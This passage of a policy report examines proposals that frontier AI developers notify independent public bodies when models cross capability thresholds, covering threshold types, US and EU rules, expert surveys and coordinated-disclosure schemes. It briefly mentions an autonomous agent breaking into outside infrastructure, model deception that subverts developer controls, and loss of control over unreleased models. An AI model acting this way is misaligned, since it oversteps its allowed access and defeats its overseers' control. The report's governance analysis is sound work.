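# Notifying independent public bodies when AI capability thresholds are exceeded

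## Thresholds, crossings and what a notification would contain

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test those models for dangerous abilities before release. Several have published safety frameworks, policies that set out in advance the levels of ability at which ordinary precautions are no longer enough and the safeguards that must then be in place. The usual example of such a level is the ability to give substantial help with a biological weapon. One proposal would require developers to tell an independent public body when a model passes one of these levels. The body would have a public mandate and be separate from the developers and, in the stricter sense of "independent", from government ministers too.

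In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts about notifying independent public bodies when AI capability thresholds are exceeded. They gave the EU AI Office, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and AI safety institutes as examples of recipients. The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. The FTC is the US agency for consumer protection and competition. AI safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are state-funded bodies that test advanced models.

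### Four kinds of threshold

A threshold is a point, fixed in advance, above which extra safeguards become necessary. The kinds differ in what they measure.

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. A Carnegie Endowment primer gives the example of a model that can interactively advise a malicious person to the point where that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Once a model crosses this threshold, the developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain it. Companies' own wording tends to be looser. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's definitions of two levels, "High" for capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for those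 that present a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new route.

A notification duty needs a capability threshold defined by capabilities alone, with safeguards treated as the response to exceeding it. Schuett and colleagues defined the threshold by capabilities and adequate safeguards together, though they noted that some people would take the term to mean capabilities alone. Under their definition, a company that already had good safeguards could claim that its model never exceeded the threshold and that it therefore had nothing to report.

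A red line is a capability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards are in place. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a forum of Western and Chinese scientists, proposed several. One would forbid systems that can replicate or upgrade themselves unless people expressly agree to this and take part in it. Another rules out systems that substantially help with designing weapons of mass destruction. Company frameworks generally treat that capability as a threshold instead, meaning that it is tolerable with safeguards. A developer could therefore have to add safeguards under one policy and stop under another, given the same test result.

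Risk thresholds limit the probability and severity of harm itself. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) sketch an AI equivalent that would cap how much a model may increase the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but, for now, too hard to evaluate reliably. They recommend that regulators or companies decide how much risk is acceptable, model how a capability could lead to harm, find the capability level at which risk would exceed the limit, and use that level to help set the capability threshold.

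A training compute threshold is a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out practical advantages of using compute: it is quantifiable, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it.

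Training compute is only a proxy for capability. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, but better algorithms and cleaner data can produce the same ability with fewer operations, and fine-tuning or added software tools can raise a model's abilities after the main training run. Capability is also an imperfect guide to risk, which depends too on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society has prepared. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since rescinded, illustrates how loose these relationships are. It required reporting from 10²⁶ operations for general models, but from 10²³, a thousandth as much, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer study, but not as the sole basis for choosing safeguards.

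### Crossings, incidents, publication and licensing

A crossing is a model passing a threshold, as determined by whoever has the authority to decide. A serious incident is an event in which harm or a legally defined breach has already occurred. A model can cross a threshold in a test laboratory without injury or damage, and serious incidents can involve models well below every threshold.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists evidence of dangerous capabilities separately from harms and near misses among the things developers should report. *The Closing Window* (2026), which argues for mandatory reporting to governments, also names capabilities and incidents separately. In the EU, the two kinds of report have different deadlines. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers that sign the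 EU's code for general-purpose models must submit a safety report before release, and must report an incident affecting critical infrastructure within two days.

Two American bills from the summer of 2026 show how little a title reveals about which events a law covers. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "critical safety incident" by four events:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft;
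- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of the model;
- deception by the model that subverts its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit it, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the second requires harm, but a test result that merely shows skill with pathogens fits none of them. The US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) does cover such a result, despite its name, because its "reportable activity" includes capabilities that could materially help people develop or use biological weapons when they could not otherwise have done so.

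Notification means sending a report to a named recipient, rather than publishing it for everyone, as the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to do with their safety frameworks. The difference matters for capabilities involving pathogens, because a detailed public account could help someone misuse them. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a US clearing house for reports of such capabilities, which would privately notify government and other defenders so that they have time to act before the information becomes public.

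Licensing is stricter than notification because the developer must wait for permission. Under a pure notification duty, a developer could send its report and release the model on the same day. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is closer to licensing. It would require developers above a compute threshold to submit models for government testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

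### Six choices and one invented case

Any notification duty has to specify what triggers it, who decides whether the trigger has been met, who receives the report, when it is due, what it must contain, and what the recipient may do next.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on day 30. On day 0, the model scores above the developer's chosen warning level on an automated test about pathogens. On day 10, early results from a trial of people with no training in biology show that those using the model do far better on planning tasks than those using only a search engine. On day 24, the developer's safety committee reviews the full analysis and concludes that the model gives novices substantial help, which is a capability threshold in the developer's framework.

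Each of those days could be the trigger. The score on day 0 is the kind that OpenAI's framework calls an "indicative threshold", a level of performance set beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that, in a government-led project, the threshold for reporting a capability should be lower than the one at which risk becomes unacceptable, which favours the earlier days. The AI Incident Reporting Act would count the reporting period from when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has occurred. That plainly covers day 24 and probably day 10, but whether it covers day 0 is debatable. A compute trigger would have been met long before day 0. Developers allocate compute well ahead of training, as recital 112 of the AI Act notes (the text is in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital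 112*), so they could send the notice months before anyone had run a pathogen test, and it would contain nothing about pathogens.

Choosing who decides whether a notification is due is awkward because the developer knows the most about the model and also has the most to lose from the answer. Under the House bill, the Secretary of Commerce would set the thresholds that determine which models the law covers, and the developer would judge whether its own finding is reportable. In the EU, the developer notifies and may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition, while the Commission can designate a model that nobody reported. In the invented case, a company committee might honestly consider the day-10 results too thin to act on, while an outside evaluator might disagree.

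Kolt and colleagues list four requirements for a government recipient: secure handling of information, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. Few bodies will meet all four, and Kolt and colleagues suggest that different agencies might receive different kinds of report, with biosecurity findings going to biosecurity specialists. Existing texts vary in how specifically they identify a recipient. The AI Act names the Commission, and the House bill names the Secretary of Commerce, who is a member of the cabinet and so fails the stricter test of independence. Google DeepMind's voluntary pledge, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes, is to share information with "appropriate government authorities", which leaves the company to work out who they are.

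The effect of a deadline depends on when it starts running, since seven days from a suspicion is a very different rule from seven days from a committee's decision. The AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires notice without delay and within two weeks at most, counted from when the model meets the condition or when it becomes known that it will. The House bill allows seven days, with faster reporting where there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. It eases the problem of when to start counting by accepting incomplete first reports and requiring supplements as material information comes in.

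Proposals differ on what a notification should contain. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes that a report identify the model and give a full account of the dangerous-capability tests and their results, the current and planned safeguards, and the computing power used in training. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training techniques because they are commercially sensitive and worth stealing. Kolt and colleagues would send much of this excluded information, including the architecture and training techniques, to government but not to other developers. The shorter list seems sufficient for the pathogen case, because a biodefence agency needs to know what the model helped novices to do and how well the safeguards held, and little of that depends on the architecture. The AI Act's notice can contain even less. It must include the information needed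 to show that the model meets the condition, according to the text reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*.

Notification schemes also differ in what the recipient may do with a report. The recipient might simply file it. In the bioweapon scenario in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, the clearing house passes the report to a working group led by the defence or health department. The group checks the finding in a government laboratory, and agencies then work with DNA-synthesis companies on better screening and may ask the developer to restrict access. The House bill would allow such responses to a threat but bar government from using a report to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. A recipient could also have the power to demand access to the model, as the Commission does under the AI Act.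 Koessler and colleagues mention a regulator that can veto the developer's decision, which would turn notification into licensing.

### The same findings under two sets of rules

Both columns below are invented, though most of the entries have a counterpart in the proposals and laws above.

| Choice | Early-warning rule | Confirmed-crossing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A test score above the warning level | A finding that the model has crossed the threshold |
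| Who decides | Nobody needs to: the score settles it | The company's safety committee |
| Recipient | An AI safety institute | A regulator |
| Deadline | 7 days | 14 days |
| Content | Raw test results, safeguards so far, tests still to come | The committee's finding and the final safeguards |
| What the recipient may do | Run its own tests and alert biodefence agencies; no penalties | Demand access to the model and impose fines |

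Under the early-warning rule, the report is due by day 7. It contains one automated score, a plan for a trial that has no results yet, and a description of unfinished safeguards. The institute then has 23 days to test the model before release. The report may also be a false alarm, since the rule requires it even if the trial later shows that novices do no better with the model than without it, so a body that receives many such reports has to be able to sort them.

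Under the confirmed-crossing rule, the company has until day 38 to report. That report is much better supported, with a completed trial and a reasoned conclusion, but the company can lawfully send it eight days after the model has gone on sale.

Cutting the second rule's deadline from fourteen days to five would bring its report forward to day 29, one day before release. Keeping the fourteen-day deadline but counting from the trial's early results would bring the report forward to day 24.

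## What the expert survey found, and how far the private sector differed

Schuett and colleagues asked experts about notification without specifying the deadlines, report contents or follow-up powers that an actual duty would need. Respondents supported it, but those in the private sector supported it less than the others did. That comparison probably rests on far fewer people than the size of the survey suggests.

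### Who answered, and what they answered

The survey was a joint project with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. The researchers invited 379 people, 268 of whom belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, which draws on government, business, academia and civil society. The other 111 were AI researchers from outside the network, at universities, non-profits and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, 166 took part and 116 reached the end. Schuett and colleagues published the results on 29 August 2025.

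Participants read 98 statements and scored each from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"), with 0 for neither. They could also answer "I don't know" or skip a statement. About 160 people scored the opening statements, but only about 116 were still answering by the statements on notification.

Of the respondents, 25.9% worked in academia, 24.1% in the public sector, 21.6% in the private sector and 20.7% in civil society, while 7.7% chose "other". These shares are consistent with a total of 116 respondents, which would put about 25 in the private sector.

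"Private sector" covers much more than frontier developers. The 54 participants who agreed to be named include staff of Microsoft, Google, IBM, the consulting firm PwC and several small companies. None of the 54 lists OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind as an affiliation, although some anonymous participants may work there. Respondents answered as individuals, so a Google employee's score does not represent Google's position.

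### Support for notification

The table gives the mean score for each notification statement, across all sectors.

| If a model exceeds... | Notify the company's board | Notify an independent public body | Notify the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| a red line | 1.38 | 1.35 | 1.26 |
| a capability threshold | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.04 |
| a training compute threshold | not asked | 0.79 | 0.65 |

A score of 1 means "somewhat agree", and average support for notifying each recipient about capability thresholds and red lines was slightly above that. Publicly disclosing when a model exceeds any threshold scored lower, at 0.81.

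Respondents also preferred notification to most other measures a company might take after exceeding a capability threshold. Only adding safeguards scored higher, at 1.23. Preparing a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, scored lower, at 0.97, as did pausing development and deployment when the company cannot put adequate safeguards in place, at 0.83.

The independent body scores higher than the government in all three rows, but only by 0.09 to 0.14, and the paper gives no margin of error for these differences. Respondents could also strongly agree with all three statements if they wanted companies to tell the board, the independent body and the government, so the table does not show whom they would choose if a company had to report to only one.

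The lower scores for compute thresholds fit respondents' doubts about compute generally. Respondents were close to neutral (0.28) on whether compute thresholds should exist, but they gave 0.79 to notifying an independent body when a model exceeds one. Some evidently thought that if such thresholds exist, someone outside the company should be told when a model exceeds them.

Respondents may have agreed to different things. The survey's definition of a capability threshold took safeguards into account, so those who followed it closely supported a report only when the safeguards were not enough for a dangerous capability. Others may have read the statement as covering every dangerous capability. The red-line result doesn't have this ambiguity, but it concerns capabilities that nobody should build, and reports about those are easier to support.

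The statements also did not specify whether the law should require notification. Someone who wants a voluntary norm and someone who wants a statute with fines could both agree that companies "should notify". There is some indirect evidence of support for compulsion. The statement that government authorities should be able to enforce the actions companies ought to take after exceeding a threshold scored 1.46, one of the highest results in the survey. However, Schuett and colleagues warn that some respondents may have read this statement as describing what makes a good threshold, not as calling for legal powers.

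The statement also made no distinction between its three example recipients, so a respondent who trusted a safety institute with pathogen results but would never send them to a consumer-protection agency had no way to record that.

Respondents had little faith in companies as sole judges of their own models. The highest-scoring of the 98 statements (1.56) was that outside parties should be able to verify whether a model has exceeded a threshold. Respondents preferred accredited third parties (1.28) for this task over state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79). They also agreed (1.44) that companies may play down risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a risk threshold. A rule that lets the company alone decide whether it has something to report would therefore give these respondents only part of what they wanted, because it would lack outside verification.

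### Agreement within a survey about thresholds

Schuett and colleagues did not ask survey participants whether thresholds are a good way to govern AI, and they acknowledge that this may have suggested to them that thresholds are desirable. Four participants complained that the fixed answer options left little room for anyone who rejected the survey's assumptions.

Some experts did raise that prior question when the researchers presented early results to an OECD expert group in November 2024. According to the OECD (2025) summary of the meeting, attendees compared thresholds to speed limits, which make sense where risk rises steeply above a certain value, and said that risk may not rise that way in other settings. The presenters reported that survey participants disagreed about what should happen after a breach. According to the final paper, most participants agreed that companies should disclose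 a breach and inform key stakeholders, but there was no consensus on what else companies should do.

Alongside the survey, the OECD ran a public consultation from 26 July to 1 October 2024. It asked six open questions, and 45 people responded. When asked what to require of systems that exceed a threshold, 15 proposed continuous monitoring and testing, and 13 proposed accountability and liability requirements, including structured notifications. One participant wanted developers to tell their board, the government and an independent body such as the EU AI Office or the FTC.

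The participant's proposal may not have been independent of the survey. Its wording was close to the survey's, the survey was open during the last two weeks of the consultation, and three people are known to have taken part in both. The consultation is better evidence of which ideas were circulating than of how many people held them.

### The private-sector gap

Schuett and colleagues compared the mean scores of private-sector participants with those of all other participants. They list five statements on which the difference was large and its confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) excluded zero.

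| Statement | Private sector | Others | Difference | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use compute thresholds to identify systems needing further scrutiny | −0.167 | 0.788 | −0.955 | −1.48 to −0.43 |
| Set separate thresholds for open models | −0.417 | 0.515 | −0.932 | −1.45 to −0.40 |
| Notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.5 | 1.333 | −0.833 | −1.35 to −0.31 |
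| The limits of model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 0.667 | 1.455 | −0.788 | −1.28 to −0.29 |
| Base capability thresholds on risk thresholds | −0.083 | 0.697 | −0.78 | −1.20 to −0.36 |

(The paper prints the first lower bound as −0.148. That must be a misprint for −1.48, since the interval would otherwise not contain the difference.)

On notification, the private-sector mean was 0.5, halfway between neutral and "somewhat agree", which indicates weaker support rather than opposition. However, private-sector respondents on average disagreed with the first two statements in the table, while the others agreed.

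Schuett and colleagues do not explain the gap, and their figures do not show whether private-sector respondents objected to notifying this recipient or to notifying anyone outside the company. Those respondents' scores for notifying the board and the government would answer this, but the paper does not break those scores down by sector. The absence of these two items from the table does not show that the sectors agreed on them, because the table appears to stop at five entries, as the paper's other rankings all do. A gap of 0.7 on notifying the government could therefore have gone unlisted.

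The published figures count against the idea that private-sector respondents were wary of reporting mainly because the tests behind a report are unreliable. On average, these respondents were less worried than the others about the limits of model evaluations (0.667 against 1.455). Some individuals may still have reasoned that way, and companies' public statements are a better guide to their motives than a score on a five-point scale.

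Another possibility is that private-sector respondents gave lower scores in general. Their scores were lower in all five listed gaps. Their average across the 98 statements would settle this, but the paper does not give it.

### How much weight the gap can bear

The paper does not give the number of people in each group for this comparison, but the means are consistent with 12 private-sector respondents and 33 others. A mean of whole-number scores is a whole number divided by the number of respondents. All five private-sector means are multiples of 1/12 (0.5 is 6/12 and −0.417 is −5/12), and all five means for the others are multiples of 1/33 (1.333 is 44/33 and 0.515 is 17/33).

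Those group sizes are inferred from the published numbers, as Schuett and colleagues don't report them. Groups of 24 and 66 would also fit, but only if all ten totals happened to be even. It is also unclear how about 25 private-sector respondents became 12. The comparison could have included only people who scored all 98 statements, without skipping any or answering "I don't know", but the paper doesn't describe such a step.

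If there were 12 private-sector respondents, one person switching from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" would move their mean by a third of a point, or two-fifths of the whole gap. A mean of 0.5 could also come from six people who somewhat agree and six who are neutral, or from seven who strongly agree, four who strongly disagree and one who is neutral. A policymaker would want to know whether the group was lukewarm or split.

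Differences between the private sector and everyone else could also arise by chance. The paper does not state the confidence level of its intervals. If it is the conventional 95%, about five of 98 comparisons would be expected to produce an interval that excludes zero even if the two groups held identical views. Schuett and colleagues do not say whether they adjusted for this, and they describe their analysis of the agreement scores as purely descriptive because of the small sample.

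The notification gap is stronger than a borderline result, however. The width of its 95% interval implies a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation in the difference) of about 0.27, and the gap is a little over three times that. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in roughly one comparison in 500. Across 98 unrelated statements, the probability of at least one such difference is nearly one in five. The strictest common correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. It would require a gap of about three and a half standard errors, which this one narrowly misses.

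These calculations are rough because the same people answered all the statements and their answers are related. There is also reason to expect the true gap to be smaller than 0.833, since the largest differences picked from a long list tend to be ones that chance has enlarged. It is fairly likely that the private-sector participants in this survey were less supportive than the rest of notifying an independent body, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. The figures provide almost no evidence about frontier developers in particular.

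### An earlier survey of AI lab staff

A survey from the previous year separates developers' answers from those of other respondents. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts what "AGI labs" should do and received 51 responses. They used AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The labs they had in mind were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. The survey used the same scale from −2 to 2 and compared the answers of 25 people from the labs, 13 from academia and 13 from civil society.

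One of the survey's 50 statements was that labs should notify an appropriate state actor before deploying powerful AI systems. Lab staff gave it a mean score of 0.5, compared with 1.5 among academics and 1.0 in civil society. The difference was not statistically significant. The researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, and with groups this small, even a full-point gap can be non-significant after that correction. The later paper apparently did not make this correction.

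Lab staff gave notifying the state a low score, even though they were the most agreeable group across all 50 statements. Their average was 1.54, against 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia, and both differences were significant, so a general tendency to give low scores cannot explain the result. They also did not seem to mind outsiders as such. They were more supportive than the other groups of letting rival labs scrutinise their work (1.2, against 0.3 in academia and 0.2 in civil society) and of giving independent researchers access to deployed models, although neither difference was significant.

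The reservations in this survey therefore seem to have been about the state as recipient. Schuett and colleagues suspected something similar about another statement, that labs should register large training runs with an appropriate state actor. They speculated that respondents were unsure which state actor would be appropriate, which the survey had deliberately left open. The 2024 survey named examples, and the private-sector mean was again 0.5. The match is more coincidence than replication, because the earlier statement covered any powerful system about to be deployed, whether or not it had exceeded a threshold, and the two surveys grouped respondents differently. Both results are weak, but because they point the same way, they are somewhat better evidence together than either is alone.

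The 2023 respondents as a whole supported reporting safety incidents, for example to a public database, more strongly than notifying a state actor before deployment. Incident reporting scored 1.7, while notification before deployment scored 0.9, one of the five lowest scores in the survey. Third-party audits of models scored 1.8. Support for incident reporting or outside audits therefore does not imply support for notifying a public body about a capability.

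### Surveys since 2024

Later surveys have covered related questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds and could see one another's reasoning and revise their ratings. AI systems with dangerous capabilities tied with competitive pressure between developers as the most severe risk. The experts assigned the most responsibility for dealing with AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as governments, regulators and standards organisations. Notifications would go from these developers to governance bodies, but the experts did not vote on how the two groups should communicate.

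*AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), reports a survey of people working in US national security. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, supported the survey. Of the 42 respondents who completed the cybersecurity questions, 93% favoured mandatory regulation to reduce cybersecurity risks, according to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. This is clearer support for legal compulsion than anything in the 2024 survey, but it comes from specialists in one field and is for regulation in general. IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* notes that the survey closed on 15 July 2026, just before it became known that an autonomous OpenAI agent had broken into outside infrastructure in the Hugging Face incident.

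Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found 89% support among Americans for requiring AI companies to publish safety-test results, and 80% for giving the federal government authority to block an AI system found to pose a risk. The experts surveyed in 2024 scored publication lower (0.81) than telling an independent body about a capability threshold (1.16). The two results are hard to compare because the poll asked about test results in general, while the expert survey asked about a model that had exceeded a threshold.

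## The case for a legal duty to notify an independent body

The surveys measure how strongly people support notification but not why. The likely reasons appear in a handful of proposals from 2024 onwards, which together make a fairly simple argument. A developer learns of a dangerous capability before anyone else and has a commercial interest in judging it harmless. Other people could prepare defences if they heard about it early enough. The developer should therefore have to tell a body with no stake in whether the capability is judged harmless, and the law should require this of every developer so that the most candid company is not put at a disadvantage.

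Few people dispute that developers are the first to know when a model exceeds a capability threshold. Product regulation applies mainly from release, but companies often use their most capable models internally before selling them (Mehta, 2026, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*). *The Closing Window* warns that a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

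A conflict of interest can bias a company's findings even when its staff are honest. Finding that a model has crossed a threshold can mean costly safeguards or a late release, and trial results can be ambiguous enough for an honest committee to lean towards the convenient reading. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend a "trust but verify" approach, in which policy draws on companies' expertise but someone independent checks their safety claims. California's governor requested the report, which takes no position on any particular bill. An independent body can check a company's claims only if the notice contains test results, because the company's conclusion alone would carry over any bias that went into it.

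A warning also loses its value quickly if it is delayed. O'Brien and colleagues' *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, which proposed the US clearing house, argues that defensive measures work only while hostile actors either do not know about the capability or cannot get hold of a model that has it. Neither condition lasts, because thieves can copy a model's weights and other developers can train an equivalent model more cheaply as methods improve. In one of the proposal's scenarios, forecasts suggest that many more actors could build a similar tool within six to twelve months. Defenders get all of that time if the developer reports the capability on the day of discovery, but may get very little if it reports only after release.

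Voluntary reporting puts companies that disclose risks at a disadvantage. Kolt and colleagues note that reporting a risk can damage a developer's reputation and increase its legal liability, and that developers may hold back unless they know their competitors will report too. Companies' commitments differed in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) quotes a commitment by Anthropic to tell the US government if a model needed stronger protections than "ASL-2", one of the levels in its safety framework. The institute found no commitment by Meta to notify governments. A legal duty on every developer would remove the advantage of staying silent. Kolt and colleagues suggest combining such a duty with a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from liability arising from what they report.

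However, if the duty applies only to what a company knows, the company can avoid it by not finding out. Kolt and colleagues warn that an obligation to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. The argument for the duty therefore works only if the law also requires developers to test their models or lets someone else test them.

### How a report would reach people who can act on it

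O'Brien and colleagues designed their scheme after interviewing 66 people from government, industry, academia and think tanks. They use "dual-use capabilities" to mean, roughly, abilities that pose a serious risk to security or public safety, some of which are also useful for defence. The scheme has three roles: finder, coordinator and defender.

The finder is whoever discovers the capability, often the developer's own test team, but it could be a contractor, an academic or a government evaluator. If the law made reporting compulsory, an outside finder would tell the developer, which would then have to report to the government. If the developer didn't, the finder could go to the government directly through a whistleblower channel. Finders would need legal protection, partly because testing can break the law. For example, someone who prompts a model into working out nuclear secrets might face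 prosecution under the Atomic Energy Act.

The report goes to the coordinator, a small government office. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that 15 staff and about $8 million a year could handle 100 to 1,000 reports. The staff would check that each finding is in the right category and decide how urgent it is. They would need a ranking system like the one CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, uses to sort software flaws by the response they call for, from "track" to "act".

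O'Brien and colleagues want the coordinator to be impartial, but every office they suggest for it is in the Department of Commerce, Homeland Security or Energy. It would be separate from the companies but still answer to a cabinet member. They also considered a coordinator outside government, which might hire staff more easily and would not need legislation. They generally preferred a government office, partly because the reports bear on national security.

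The coordinator would then send the report to a working group of defenders, led by an agency that already deals with the threat: the health department for biological weapons, CISA for cyberattacks, and the National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear weapons. No existing agency is an obvious choice to lead on models that act autonomously or evade control, so the coordinator would handle those cases. The president and the National Security Council would hear about the gravest risks, such as a threat of hundreds of deaths.

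In one of the proposal's invented scenarios, a company finds partway through a training run that its model can discover and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure without human help. It tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA verifies the result, finds it alarming and informs the National Security Council, while the company tightens security around the model and restricts its use. Over the following year, government agencies and the company use the model to find weaknesses in power grids and other systems so that operators can fix them. When a hostile state builds a comparable model a year later, its attacks achieve very little. The scenario is favourable in that CISA has the skill to check the finding, the company cooperates, and the rival is a year behind.

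O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to make reporting compulsory because the 2023 executive order had a weak legal basis. The order relied on a power that earlier governments had used only for limited surveys of the defence industry, and companies could have challenged the use of that power for a permanent reporting system.

Mehta extends the scheme to models that companies use only internally. Mehta also gives another reason for sending every report to the same place, which is that the recipient could see when several developers cross the same threshold within a few months, while no single company could. Mehta acknowledges that the data for detecting such patterns do not yet exist, and would start with a voluntary pilot that could later become law.

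### What the scheme borrows from software security

The scheme is loosely modelled on how security researchers handle software flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, and the details become public after the maker has had time to write a fix. Sometimes a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University manages the process. O'Brien and colleagues keep the private warning, the coordinator and the head start for defenders.

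*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains why disclosure tends to help defenders in software. The maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, so they gain little from disclosure. Other fields lack these advantages. There is still no vaccine for HIV, so publishing how to make a similar virus would do little for defence. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and found no fully effective remedy except giving up master keys.

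Dangerous capabilities often resemble the master-key problem more than the software flaw. A company that hears about a flaw in its software can remove it. With a dangerous capability, the weakness an attacker would exploit is outside the developer's product, for example in a hospital's computers, the screening of DNA orders or the human immune system. The developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, but that doesn't affect a rival's model with the same ability.

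The analogy works best for cyberattacks, because a model that is good at finding software flaws can help defenders patch them first. It is much weaker for pathogens, since a vaccine could easily take longer than the six to twelve months in the proposal's scenario. The proposal's biological measures, such as better screening of DNA orders, mostly just make an attack harder. O'Brien and colleagues also accept that good defences against some capabilities may be impossible, in which case an early report would help governments limit who develops or obtains them. But a duty to notify does not by itself give anyone the power to impose such limits. The case for notification alone is therefore stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

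Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about publication, which informs both attackers and defenders. A confidential report gives attackers far less information, but it still helps defenders only if they can do something useful with it.

### Who would see which information

Kolt and colleagues focus more on how to divide the information among recipients. Their proposal covers three kinds of information, and the table adds examples from their biosecurity list.

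| Kind of information | Biosecurity examples | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Biology papers and datasets used in training; methods of improving the model's biological abilities | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Test results on whether the model can explain how to obtain or make a dangerous pathogen | Government, participating developers and independent experts |
| Mitigations | Data left out of training; identity checks on customers | Government, participating developers and independent experts |

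Developers would receive information from the scheme only if they contributed to it, which would give them a reason to join and stop others from benefiting without contributing. Reports to other developers and outside experts could omit the reporting developer's name to protect its reputation, but trusted government recipients would see the name.

These divisions protect trade secrets better than they protect the public from dangerous knowledge. Competitors would not see training methods, but they and academics would see evidence that a model can help make a pathogen. Kolt and colleagues partly address this by requiring expert recipients to have very good information security and suggesting that developers might share information about dangerous capabilities with only some government bodies. For the most hazardous biological findings, it would be safer to make that restriction the rule and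 give other developers only a general warning.

Their proposal supports reporting more clearly than it supports a legal duty linked to capability thresholds. They describe both a voluntary and a compulsory version, and leave open whether a report should be due at a fixed time before or after release or when a model reaches a threshold. They say a threshold may be harder to define. Three of the ten authors worked on the paper at Google DeepMind, so some people at a frontier developer were willing to co-author a detailed reporting scheme.

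### Who argues for it now

*The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, is close to the full proposal. It calls for compulsory reports to governments on capabilities, incidents and stocks of computing hardware, and for legal protection for whistleblowers. It argues that these rules should be in place before anyone develops AI that can automate AI research. It does not require the recipient of these reports to be independent of ministers.

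Civil society groups have recently pushed harder for related measures. On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the US Senate (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories include Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and the Future of Life Institute. They cite the summer's AI incidents and complain that companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They want the government to set binding safety standards, independent auditors to examine models and their development, and Congress to leave states free to pass stricter laws.

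The letter does not ask for developers to notify anyone when a model crosses a threshold. A safety standard sets out what a developer must do, and an audit checks whether it has done so. Congress could require both and still leave officials unaware of a new capability until the next audit. It could also require prompt notification without setting any standard for what the developer does next. The measures would work well together, since an auditor could look for findings that the company should have reported. The signatories distrust companies' judgement of their own products for much the same reasons as supporters of notification do, and many would probably welcome a duty to notify.

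### False alarms, leaks and capture

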